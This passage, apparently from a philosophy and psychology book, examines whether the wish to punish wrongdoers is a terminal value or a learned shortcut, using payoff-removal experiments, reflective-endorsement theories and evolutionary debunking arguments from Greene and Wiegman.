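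### Seven useless fines

A small calculation shows how long a stored value can outlast its payoff. Suppose that punishing a cheat costs a woman 0.2 and brings her 1 in better treatment, so that each fine leaves her 0.8 better off. Her stored value for punishing starts at zero. After each fine it moves a fifth of the way towards the latest result, which makes her learning rate 0.2:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

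The stored value is 0.16 after one fine, 0.29 after two and about 0.71 after ten.

Now the benefit ends, and she knows it. Each further fine costs her 0.2 and brings nothing. If she recomputes, the value of punishing drops to −0.2 immediately and she stops. If she relies on the stored value, it falls only as the useless fines add up:

| Useless fines so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
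| Stored value | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

She keeps punishing as long as the value is above zero, so she imposes seven useless fines at a total cost of 1.4. A researcher who stopped watching after the fifth would see the motive persist every time, even though its payoff was gone.

A longer history of successful punishment would make little difference. Her stored value can never rise above 0.8, and starting from there she would impose eight useless fines instead of seven. The learning rate matters much more. Starting from 0.8, she would impose 32 useless fines if her learning rate were 0.05, and 80 if it were 0.02, which is more than the 54 games each man in Zurich played.

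### Why a shortcut should fade

The calculation suggests a better version of the payoff-removal test, in which a researcher removes the payoff and then tracks whether the motive weakens over repeated cases without it. The motive should fade if only a stored value sustains it. But someone who wants cheats to suffer for its own sake gets what she wants from every hidden fine, so she has no disappointment to learn from.

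Other social behaviour does fade this way. According to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, much research shows that people in public goods games, where each player can pay into a shared pot, eventually learn to keep their money when that earns them the most.

Moral choices can shift quickly too. Maier and colleagues gave people 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of costs and benefits, and told them the outcome after each decision. When breaking the rule always worked out well, the share of people who chose to break it rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. When breaking it always worked out badly, the share fell from 56% to 44%.

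In a second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they would feel about performing harmless versions of usually harmful acts, such as firing a prop gun. The answers were much the same whichever way the dilemmas had turned out (*d* = 0.06). One reading is that people quickly changed their minds about consequences while their stored aversions hardly changed. If so, stored values may take far longer than a laboratory session to fade. But the written dilemmas gave people little reason to feel differently about prop guns.

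A fair test of whether a motive fades must also let people experience the results of their actions. Gillan and colleagues hid the results after the announcement, which kept the players' stored values from changing. The men in Zurich likewise were not told what their hidden fines had achieved.

People must also be able to recognise the useless cases. A stored value belongs to an action in a particular setting, so people can hate the thought of swinging a hammer at a shin but happily swing one at a nail. If a hidden fine feels like an ordinary quarrel with a cheat, ordinary quarrels may keep reinforcing the stored value.

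Punishment might also decline because people are tired of the game or are running out of money, so the researcher needs a comparison group that still benefits from punishing. The decline would suggest a shortcut only if it were steeper among people who no longer benefit. The argument from the Zurich experiment relies on the average size of a hidden fine over all of a man's games, which cannot show whether his fines declined.

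### Why an inherited disposition need not fade

So far the woman has learned to punish, and she can unlearn it. But a stored value only estimates how much reward an action brings, and ordinary learning doesn't change the reward function, which determines what counts as a reward. Suppose natural selection has given her a reward function in which a cheat's loss is worth 0.5 in itself. Each useless fine then brings her a net reward of 0.3, so her stored value for punishing will settle at 0.3 and she will keep punishing indefinitely.

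MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated something close to this. Their agents could steal from one another and punish thieves, and they learned from experience which actions were rewarding. An agent's number of offspring depended on the objective rewards it collected, but the subjective rewards that guided its learning evolved across generations. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that no experience could undo. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they quickly dropped it when their victims didn't punish them.

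MacGlashan and colleagues then found a similar pattern in people, who were flexible about theft but rigid about punishment. This is close to the test the objection calls for, and it is evidence against a learned shortcut that people could unlearn as easily. It does not show that the rigidity is inborn, since a very low learning rate for punishment would look much the same in a short experiment. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, trace the difference between the thief and the victim to how the two learn from each other.

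Even if an inherited taste for punishing cheats spread because it deterred thieves, people who have it could still value punishment for its own sake. Punishment would be a proxy for safety in the sense that the taste for it spread by keeping people safe. A motive that never fades is good evidence against a learned shortcut, but it may still be an inherited proxy of this kind.

### What brain scans add

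*The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2004) used brain scans to test whether people find punishment rewarding. In a game of trust, one man could send his 10 units of money to an anonymous partner. The researchers quadrupled the sum, which brought the partner's total to 50 units, and the partner could return half or keep it all. If he kept it all, the first man had a minute to decide on a punishment while the researchers scanned his brain.

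Each man went through four versions. In one, punishing cost him money, and in another it was free. In a third, the punishment was symbolic and took nothing from the partner. In the last, punishing cost money again, but a random device had decided that the partner would keep everything. The researchers analysed the scans of 14 men. A region called the caudate nucleus, which helps to process rewards, was more active when the partner had chosen to cheat and the punishment would take money from him.

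To test whether the caudate activity was just an effect of punishing heavily, de Quervain and colleagues looked at the 11 men who had all imposed the maximum punishment when it was free. Those with more caudate activity spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. The researchers conclude that the activity reflects the satisfaction a man expects from punishing. They therefore deny that the punishers were altruists in the psychological sense, even though their punishing may benefit the cheat's later partners.

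None of this shows that punishment is a terminal value. De Quervain and colleagues support their reading of the caudate partly by citing studies in which it responds to money, which people value as a means. In recordings from monkeys, certain midbrain cells at first fire when the animal gets juice, but once a visual signal reliably comes before the juice, they fire at the signal instead. The brain's reward circuits respond to things that predict a reward as well as to the reward itself, so we should expect activity in them whether punishing is an end, a means or a shortcut.

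The activity was in the caudate. Gillan and colleagues note that other research links this region to choices that take account of results, and links habits to a neighbouring region, the putamen. So the men were probably after some result and not merely acting out of habit, although a single brain region is a weak guide to what anyone is thinking. The scans cannot show which result they were after. A symbolic punishment takes nothing from the cheat and gives him less reason to behave better next time, so the comparison fits either a wish to make him lose something or a wish to change his behaviour. If the men did expect satisfaction, Butler's reply to the cynic applies to them as well.

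### When a means becomes an end

Defenders of the payoff-removal test can also accept the history the objection describes but deny that this history matters. People may well have learned to punish because punishing brought benefits, and then come to want it for its own sake.

John Stuart Mill described such a change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that money has no more appeal in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people first want it for what it will buy. Yet many come to want to own it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill was in effect applying the payoff-removal test to the miser, and he accepted the result as showing that the miser values money for its own sake. He concluded that money, once a means to the miser's happiness, had become part of it. He thought that people could come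 to love virtue for its own sake in the same way.

The psychologist Gordon Allport generalized this in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Many psychologists of his day traced every adult motive back to a few basic needs, such as hunger. Allport's counterexample is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more. Hunger explains how he came to love the sea, but it no longer sustains that love.

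Allport's theory can seem to apply too widely, since it would be odd to say that a player who keeps paying for worthless coins has come to love pressing keys. Allport later distinguished routines and addictions that persist from interests and values that a person has made part of who they are. Only these interests and values look like ends in Mill's sense.

One way to tell a stored shortcut from a motive to get something for its own sake is to see whether the person will find new means to the thing. The banker might buy a boat or take a house on the coast. The players in the coin game only repeated what they had been doing, and when they saw the worthless coins, they left most of them there. The men in Zurich look more like the banker. They had presumably never fined anyone through a computer before, and they adjusted their fines to how badly the other player had behaved and to whether he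 or the computer had made the choice.

This comparison supports the defenders but isn't decisive, because people may store a value for choosing a goal as well as for making a movement. Someone making coffee can adopt the goal of getting milk because that has worked out well before, and then plan how to get it. In the same way, a man could adopt the goal of punishing a cheat because that has usually worked out well, and then pursue it by whatever means are available in the laboratory.

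A creature can seek something as an end even when it is useful only as a means. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave simulated creatures a fitness score and searched for the reward function that would lead them to score highest. In one simulated world, the score depended only on how much of the time a creature was not hungry, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The most successful reward functions also rewarded relief from thirst. The creatures did best when they sought water for itself, although it improved their fitness only by allowing them to eat.

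In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) went further and let the reward functions evolve by inheritance and mutation. Positive rewards for food emerged without anyone designing them. In both cases, though, a creature's reward function stays fixed for life, while Mill's miser changes his within one lifetime. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey comes closer to the miser's case with an algorithm that revises the reward function as the agent learns.

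In people, the change may come about through the reasons they give themselves. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes how a person acts and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. He argues that people often then adopt them. A woman who fines a cheat out of habit might conclude that she must have wanted him to suffer, and from then on really want it.

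Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz reach a similar conclusion about kindness in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018). People may have an inborn desire to help somebody for that person's sake, and they may also acquire a desire to help because helping has brought them rewards. Piccinini and Schulz count both desires as ultimate, although they describe the learned one as a desire to help for the helper's own sake. If they are right, a wish to punish that began in the same way as the learned desire could be a terminal value too.

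### Present role or history

Defenders and critics of the test could agree about everything that has happened to the woman who punishes cheats and still disagree about whether punishment is a terminal value for her. The defenders think "terminal" describes the part a motive plays now. If she pursues a cheat's loss, plans for it, gives up other things for it and has no further aim in view, then it is one of her ends, however she came by it. The case of the man who still runs ten years after he stopped caring about his weight supports their view, and so does parents' love for their children, which evolved because it was useful.

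The critics can reply that a stored value is an estimate and can be wrong. The number for turning east in the maze estimates how much reward lies that way. If the reward is gone, the number is out of date, and a few more trips will correct it. Experience can't correct the reward function in the same way, because it isn't an estimate of anything. On this view, calling a stored value terminal confuses what a person wants with her record of where she has found it.

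I think the critics are right about motives that fade. Whether a motive would fade after disappointing results is a fact about the motive now, so their point need not be about its history. A defender can therefore accept their point and say that the woman who would give up after seven useless fines was relying on a shortcut all along.

The harder case is a woman who learned to punish because it kept her safe, and who would now keep punishing however often it failed to protect her. The defenders say that punishment has become one of her ends, while the critics say that she is still pursuing safety by a method that no longer works. Both expect her to behave the same way, so watching her impose more hidden fines will not settle their disagreement, which is about whether she is making a mistake.

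## The second test: would the person endorse the motive after reflection?

One way to decide whether the woman is making a mistake is to ask whether she would still punish if she knew everything relevant about what her fines achieve and had thought about it carefully. By this test, punishing is one of her real ends if she would carry on, and otherwise it never was.

People already correct some of their wants in this way. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin. It is petrol, and he would stop wanting to drink it if he knew. But he is wrong only about the means, since he wanted gin all along. Defenders of reflective endorsement make the bolder claim that information and careful thought can also correct what people want for its own sake.

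### Four versions of the better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, without being told which desires are good. Any desire that survives this counts as rational, whatever it is a desire for.

Brandt's procedure would require a woman who fines cheats out of habit to picture, each time she felt the urge, the cheat walking off unaware and treating the next person just as badly. If only a stored value sustains her urge, we might expect the urge to weaken, much as it would after seven useless fines. The procedure therefore partly repeats, in imagination, the test of whether a motive fades.

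*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) instead asks what a fully informed version of the person would advise. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids.

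Railton doesn't simply ask what Lonnie-Plus wants, because Lonnie-Plus has no use for some things that Lonnie badly needs, such as more information. Overton (1996) gives a similar reason for treating a person's better self as an adviser rather than a model. A tense man's better self might stay calm in a quarrel, but the man would be foolish to copy behaviour he can't manage.

But clear fluids are only a means to feeling better. Railton's procedure identifies what is good for Lonnie, and much of that is instrumental. To find Lonnie's ends, we would also have to ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want for its own sake.

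In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is valuable exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. The woman would have to imagine, in as much detail as she could, a cheat suffering when nobody benefits, and then see whether she wanted to want that. Lewis accepted that the answer depends on what people are like. He denied that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would.

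Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium, thought that morality needs more than this. The people of Leningrad fought for their city because they loved it, and they could happily admit that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there. But someone who fights for justice thinks that justice merits her devotion. She would be alarmed to learn that only her upbringing explained her devotion, because she could then no longer say that people who care nothing for justice are mistaken. Smith concluded that we look for reasons that would convince any rational creature.

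Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) ties what is desirable to what a person would desire if she were fully rational. According to Overton, Smith expects fully rational people to reach the same desires, whatever desires they start with. Overton sees no reason to expect this, since reasoning might leave some of a person's arbitrary desires unchanged, and few people want to end up with the same desires as everyone else.

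The woman's retributive wish to see cheats suffer would pass Brandt's test if it survived any amount of vivid information. It would still fail Smith's test if other people who were equally rational and well informed did not share it.

### Asking why, and asking again

Nobody can interview a fully informed person, so practical methods rely on an ordinary person thinking harder than usual. The simplest method is to keep asking why. Clearer Thinking (2023), which makes online tools for thinking about one's values, illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which Alex asks why Jordan spends so much time on the violin. Jordan says that playing expresses emotions that words can't, that expressing them brings self-connection and catharsis, and that these bring happiness and inner peace. When Alex asks why happiness and inner peace matter, Jordan says they matter for their own sake, and Alex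 stops asking.

The method is quick, but it can lead people to keep giving reasons after they have named something they value for its own sake. Each "why?" implies there must be a further answer, and happiness is nearly always available as one. Butler would point out that playing may make Jordan happy because Jordan already cares about expressing those emotions, in which case expressing them could be an end too.

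The method can also stop too soon with punishment. Asked why she wants the thief fined, the woman may say, "Because he took my money." She has named no further aim, and if she wants retribution, she may have nothing to add. But someone who wants to discourage thieves could give the same answer because she takes the deterrent effect for granted. To tell the two apart, the questioner would have to ask whether she would still want the fine if the thief never learned of it, which is the payoff-removal test posed as a question.

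Clearer Thinking also offers an Intrinsic Values Test, an online tool that helps people find their intrinsic values and compare them with other people's. Its researchers used the answers of 2,106 people who finished the test to identify common values. They also studied which values best predict membership in particular groups, and found that "That those who do bad things are punished" was among the seven values most associated with being conservative in the United States and the seven most associated with being male.

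Those lists show what sets a group apart, not what most of its members think. They suggest that some people will call punishment an intrinsic value when they see it on a list, but they don't show whether those people would still say so after separating punishment from safer streets.

### An interview about choices

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from choices instead of abstract words. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Of these two criteria, only intimacy reflects something she cherishes.

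They built a chatbot to find such criteria and tried it on 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions someone might ask an AI system, such as how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and said what the system should consider in answering. The chatbot then asked what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to enable. It could also ask for a story about the participant's own life or someone they admired.

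After the chatbot had a list of criteria, it checked that they were not merely means to something else and turned them into a "values card", which the participant could edit until satisfied. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". In a later stage, participants read stories about a person moving from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser.

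The cards can distinguish between values that share a name. One card for honesty is about admitting how weak your evidence is, and another is about saying what feels true to you. A similar interview about justice might distinguish people who attend to how much a thief deserves to lose from people who attend to whether others will be safe from him.

None of the three questions was about punishing a criminal, though, and one of the chatbot's prompts could mislead a retributivist. If she says that thieves should be punished and the chatbot asks what good thing this rule enables, she may name public safety even though she had been thinking only of what thieves deserve. The check for instrumental criteria is also just another question in the same chat. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, which shows that people recognised themselves in the results,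 but not that the interview had identified what they value for its own sake.

### Philosophers who kept retribution

Some people still endorse retribution after reflecting on it for much longer than a 15-minute interview allows. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant imagined an island people who decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He held that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that everyone receives what his deeds deserve. Kant endorsed this punishment even though no society would remain for it to protect.

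The legal philosopher Michael Moore took seriously the suspicion that retributive judgements come from cruelty or resentment. In *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987), he asked readers to imagine that they had done something terrible. He expected them to feel deeply guilty and to judge that they deserved to suffer. He thought guilt was a more trustworthy guide, since people don't resent themselves the way they resent an enemy. He argued that if we would hold ourselves to that standard, we should hold other wrongdoers to it too, because excusing them would mean treating them as less responsible than we are.

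Moore's argument is a stronger reply to the charge of malice than to a doubt about guilt itself. A guilty person may want above all to make amends, and might agree to suffer only because suffering seems to be part of making amends.

In *Punishment, Values, and Justifications*, Zaibert (2018) grants that suffering is normally bad but argues that a situation can be better as a whole when a wrongdoer suffers as he deserves, even if nothing good follows. He admits that it isn't clear when this happens, how much value it adds or why. He also thinks that forgiveness, the deliberate refusal to inflict deserved suffering, is valuable in itself, so someone who punishes justly still gives up something of value and may reasonably feel remorse. A person who agreed with Zaibert after long reflection would value both deserved suffering and forgiveness for their own sake, even though the two conflict.

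Leora Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, argues that retributivists generally don't think suffering is good in itself. They share the view that it is right or good to punish people who deserve it, because they deserve it. She suggests that the best versions of retributivism rest on the equal worth of persons, which a wrongdoer violates and to which punishment is a fitting response. If so, the wish to punish looks like a realizer desire, with respect for persons as the end. Two people may therefore both endorse retribution after reflection yet have different terminal values.

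### Philosophers who gave it up

Martha Nussbaum, in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), reaches the opposite conclusion. She holds that anger includes the idea that it would be good for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that we should give this idea up. Making an offender suffer doesn't restore what the victim lost, so she thinks societies should punish to deter, and put their effort into education, nutrition, housing and work. Vincent Chiao also argues for replacing retribution with an approach based on public welfare. Erin Kelly argues that the language of blame has helped make American criminal justice excessively harsh.

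Dahan Katz replies that nobody has to choose between retribution and welfare. A retributivist detests the original crime at least as much as anyone else and can support all of Nussbaum's programmes for preventing it. Dahan Katz also notes that Kelly's claim is empirical and that the evidence for it is little more than correlations.

Even if Kelly is right, a person who gives up retribution because it fills prisons has rejected it for its effects. She is like the woman who regrets her vindictiveness only because it keeps costing her 10 pence. Nussbaum's point that payback doesn't restore losses should sway people who had vaguely hoped it would, but a retributivist who never expected this learns nothing new from it.

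In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit rejected retribution more fundamentally, arguing that nobody could ever deserve to suffer because nobody is responsible for what they do in the way desert would require. Someone who came to agree with him, and so stopped seeing any point in a thief's suffering, would no longer value retribution for its own sake.

Able people have thought about retribution for decades and still disagree. Brandt could accept that each side has found its own rational desires, but Smith would have to say that if retribution is a moral requirement, anyone who rejects it after full reflection has made a mistake.

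### What happens when people stop to think

Philosophers aren't typical people, and many of them began with a theory to defend. Experiments give some idea of how reflection affects everyone else.

In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer pays to punish a greedy partner. Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered immediately, but 60% to 80% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

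The ten-minute wait evidently made people much less willing to punish, but it may only have let them calm down, since they learned nothing new while they waited. They may also have continued to think that the greedy partner deserved to lose, but decided that they would rather have the money.

Anger can also carry over to people who had nothing to do with it. Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, used a film clip to make participants angry and then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which somebody had caused harm. The anger made them more punitive, but less so if they expected to justify their judgements to someone else. Reflection seems to have reduced a distortion, as Brandt and Railton would hope.

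Longer deliberation can change policy views as well. In 1994, about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend in Manchester reading about crime, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that fewer participants afterwards thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime. A person can change their mind about prison as a means of fighting crime without caring any less about desert.

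A closer test would be to describe a punishment that benefits nobody, present the best arguments on both sides, and ask people for their verdict some days later, when they are no longer angry.

### Reasons that run out

The test assumes that people can say what they value and why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. The men in Zurich, whose ratings of retribution did not predict how they punished, may have been equally unaware of their motives.

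A defender can reply that the test is about what the person would approve of, not what caused her choice, and that she may know well enough what she would approve of. This reply works only if she knows which motive she is approving. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Railton's adviser has full information about the person's psychology, so he would know where Betty's passion came from. Real people have to learn such things from evidence, and some of the best evidence about motives for punishment comes from payoff-removal experiments, such as those with hidden fines. Reflective endorsement can't replace the payoff-removal test if it relies on that test for facts about people's motives.

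People may also hold on to a judgement after losing every argument for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in an unpublished but widely cited 2000 study. Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many participants said this was wrong and pointed to harms the story had ruled out. When the interviewer reminded them of this, they often admitted they couldn't explain their view but didn't change it.

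*The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman, 2015) found that participants often didn't believe the story's assurances that the siblings would come to no harm. Participants who still expected harm had a good reason to object. Very few people accepted the assurances and still condemned the act without being able to offer a reason. *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (Cillian McHugh and colleagues, 2017) found some people who admitted having no reasons or who only repeated that the act was wrong, so moral dumbfounding is probably real but less common than it first seemed.

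The same doubt applies to punishment, because people who are told that a punishment will deter nobody may not believe it. They may then defend the punishment as a deterrent, even though the researcher thinks she has ruled out that reason.

Even real dumbfounding is ambiguous. If the woman wants thieves to suffer for its own sake, she must eventually have no further reason to give, and "he deserves it" may be her last one. She would be no more confused than Jordan, who can't say what happiness is for. But she would also have no reason to give if her motive were a stored value. Some people dislike hitting a plastic pipe with a hammer even though they know it will hurt nobody.

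### The order of the arguments

If a person's conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, it may reflect the order of the arguments more than her values. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up, encouraging philosophers to reflect did not noticeably reduce the effect.

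Carlsmith doubts that considering things in many different orders and keeping whatever survives them all would always leave one answer. Two people who eventually read the same books may still end up with different values if one meets a friend who loves the Stoics ten years before the other does. He thinks we can often accept this. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else.

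Retribution is probably a harder case than bricks. Philosophers who know the same arguments disagree thoroughly about it, so one person might well endorse or reject it after reflection, depending on her starting point.

### Reflection that makes new desires

Full information may change people so much that their verdict no longer shows what they wanted before. In *Full-Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel pointed out that an ideal adviser would have to know what very different lives are like from the inside. An adviser who knows every way of life can't easily share the experience of an Amish woman who has never heard of the alternatives, because not having heard of them is part of that experience. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asked why anyone should accept the authority of a being with such different capacities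 and concerns.

Railton acknowledges part of the difficulty in a footnote, where he concedes that giving someone the information needed to measure her interests may change those interests. He compares this to how merely asking people about their preferences can shift them, and he calls for caution rather than scepticism. His reply is fair if the change is small and we can correct for it.

Reflection's effect on desires is harder to correct for when changing them is the purpose of reflecting. Smith, as Overton quotes him, writes that systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old". An underived desire is one that doesn't rest on another, so this kind of reflection gives a person new terminal values. A woman who began by fining cheats out of habit could read Kant, see how well a general concern for desert would unify her scattered reactions, and come to want retribution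 for its own sake. Her endorsement would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence of what she wanted when she first fined someone.

Carlsmith thinks the problem goes deeper, because people are a jumble of conflicting desires and habits, with no stored list of final values for reflection to read off. A person has to decide what sort of reflection to trust, and her present views may conflict about that too. If she trusts whatever her reflective self would choose, her reasoning is circular, because almost any process, including brainwashing, could produce a self that approves of that process. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing them. They can still treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers, but they don't have to obey them.

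A defender of the test can accept much of this objection. If the question is how the woman should live from now on, it may not matter whether reflection revealed her values or created them. The objection is serious when someone uses the test to establish what she already wants. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base AI goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, has the same problem.

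### Wanting without approving, and approving without wanting

Harriet, another of Carlsmith's examples, has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Many versions of reflective endorsement would not count the desire among her values. But Carlsmith asks why her wish should automatically override the desire, since both are desires. The wish may well deserve to win when she decides how to act, but while her sadism lasts, she still wants her colleague's suffering for its own sake. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a motive was instrumental.

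People can also approve of a motive without having it. Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever he benefits from it. The knave can agree that cheating is unjust and still ask, "But what is that to me?" Similarly, a reader persuaded by Kant might accept that a murderer deserves to die but feel no wish to see it happen. She might even wish she cared more.

A person might also endorse the motive for policy reasons. A judge who has thought for years about sentencing might firmly believe that courts should give offenders what they deserve, because he expects people to take revenge themselves otherwise. As long as he still expected this, he would endorse retribution however much he reflected, even though he wants it only as a means to peace.

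## The third test: does the motive survive an explanation of its origin?

Suppose a woman wants thieves to suffer for its own sake and, after years of careful thought, still approves of wanting it. She then learns that people tend to feel this way because those of their ancestors who hit back lost less to thieves. The third test is whether she should still hold her view of what thieves deserve after learning this.

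Some views shouldn't survive an explanation of their origin. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "often" or "take", and to forget the instruction. The participants then read about a student representative who chose debate topics that would appeal to many people, in a description that contained one of the two words. Many of those who saw their own word judged his behaviour somewhat wrong. "It just seems like he's up to something," one explained. A participant who found out about the hypnosis would have no reason left to suspect him. He might still be up to something, because a belief held for a bad reason can be true.

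### The argument in steps

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of such arguments. One premise names the cause of a belief. Another says that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it leads people to true beliefs only by luck. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, applied this kind of argument to retribution in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). His argument runs roughly as follows:

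1. People believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when nobody benefits, because of feelings such as anger and outrage.
2. People have these feelings because punishing cheats helped their ancestors to cooperate, and so to leave more descendants.
3. The feelings would have spread for this reason whether or not wrongdoers deserve to suffer.
4. A belief is unjustified if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true, and nothing else supports it.
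5. So, unless something else supports it, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is unjustified.

Greene allows that the belief could still be true. But in *Moral Tribes* (2013) he says it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if the true principles of justice matched feelings that natural selection gave us to stabilize cooperation.

The argument assumes that people want punishment for its own sake. Greene points out that natural selection could have given people a desire for future cooperation and the ability to see that punishment promotes it. He thinks selection instead gave them a direct desire to punish, just as it gave them hunger rather than a desire for nutrients. Anyone who cites Greene to show that people really want deterrence is therefore misreading him.

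His evidence that feelings drive punishment includes a game that Deborah Small and George Loewenstein (2005) ran, in which cooperative players could pay to fine selfish ones. They asked some players how much they wanted to punish "uncooperative subject #4", and asked others about the uncooperative subject whose number they were about to draw. Players punished almost twice as much on average when the number had already been drawn, and they also reported more anger and blame. Since drawing the number earlier doesn't make a selfish player deserve a larger fine, the result is a good reason to distrust people's sense of how much punishment he deserves, but a weaker reason to doubt that he deserves any.

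Kant would say that the belief has other support in a theory of what justice requires. Greene answers with a story about Alice, who explains her opinions of the men she dates by their wit, kindness or self-absorption. But she has liked every man who was at least six feet four and none who was shorter. Her talk of wit looks like rationalization, and Greene suspects that theories of punishment are rationalizations too when their conclusions keep matching their authors' anger.

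The suspicion is fair, but the theories still need to be examined. Some of Alice's tall men may really be witty. Greene also admits that Kant sometimes followed his theory against his feelings, as when he held that it is wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where a friend is hiding.

### Pinocchio and the bullies

Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, thinks that Greene's argument proves too much, because natural selection also explains why people think pain is bad, and Greene needs that belief to judge punishments by their results. Wiegman therefore challenges a narrower claim, that the value of punishing is partly or wholly independent of its consequences.

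Wiegman imagines that Geppetto is building a cyborg boy, Pinocchio, and wants him to look slightly scrawny. Geppetto foresees that bullies will pick on Pinocchio but will soon leave him alone if he always fights back. He can't rely on Pinocchio to work this out in the middle of a fight, so he gives him an urge to resist bullies whatever the immediate result. Pinocchio grows up believing that resisting bullies is valuable apart from its consequences. Wiegman argues that if Pinocchio learned about Geppetto's reasoning, he should stop treating the urge as evidence for that belief, because Geppetto installed it purely for its consequences.

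Wiegman thinks that anger may have a similar history. His example is an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), who gave each member of a four-person group 20 units of money. Every unit put into a common project paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so the group gained but the contributor lost. By the sixth round, 59% of players put in nothing. When players could also pay one unit to take three from somebody else, 39% put in everything by the sixth round. Players never met the same person twice, yet they punished free riders, and did so just as often in the last round, when nobody could benefit later in the game. Punishment increased the cooperation that benefited the group, even though the punishers could not expect to gain from it.

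Wiegman then asks how a retributive intuition could indicate that punishment has value apart from its consequences. One thing indicates another only if one produces the other or both have a common source. He argues that the intuition can't give punishment this value, because natural selection favors the intuition only where it deters, while punishment is supposed to have the value even where it deters nobody. The value doesn't explain the intuition either, since people would have the intuition even if punishment had no such value. And it is hard to see what single fact could both make an intuition useful and make punishment good in itself. Wiegman concedes that the intuition would indicate the value if God had arranged for the two to match, as Butler believed.

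Wiegman denies only that the intuition gives us any reason to think that punishment is good in itself. Pinocchio may still be wise to go on resisting bullies, since the urge protects him. A court might also do well to sentence people according to desert, provided that it adopts the rule because of the good the rule does. In a later chapter, Wiegman extends the argument to the claim that punishment is right in itself, which matters because many retributivists think it right to punish wrongdoers without thinking that their suffering is good.

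### Beliefs and bare desires

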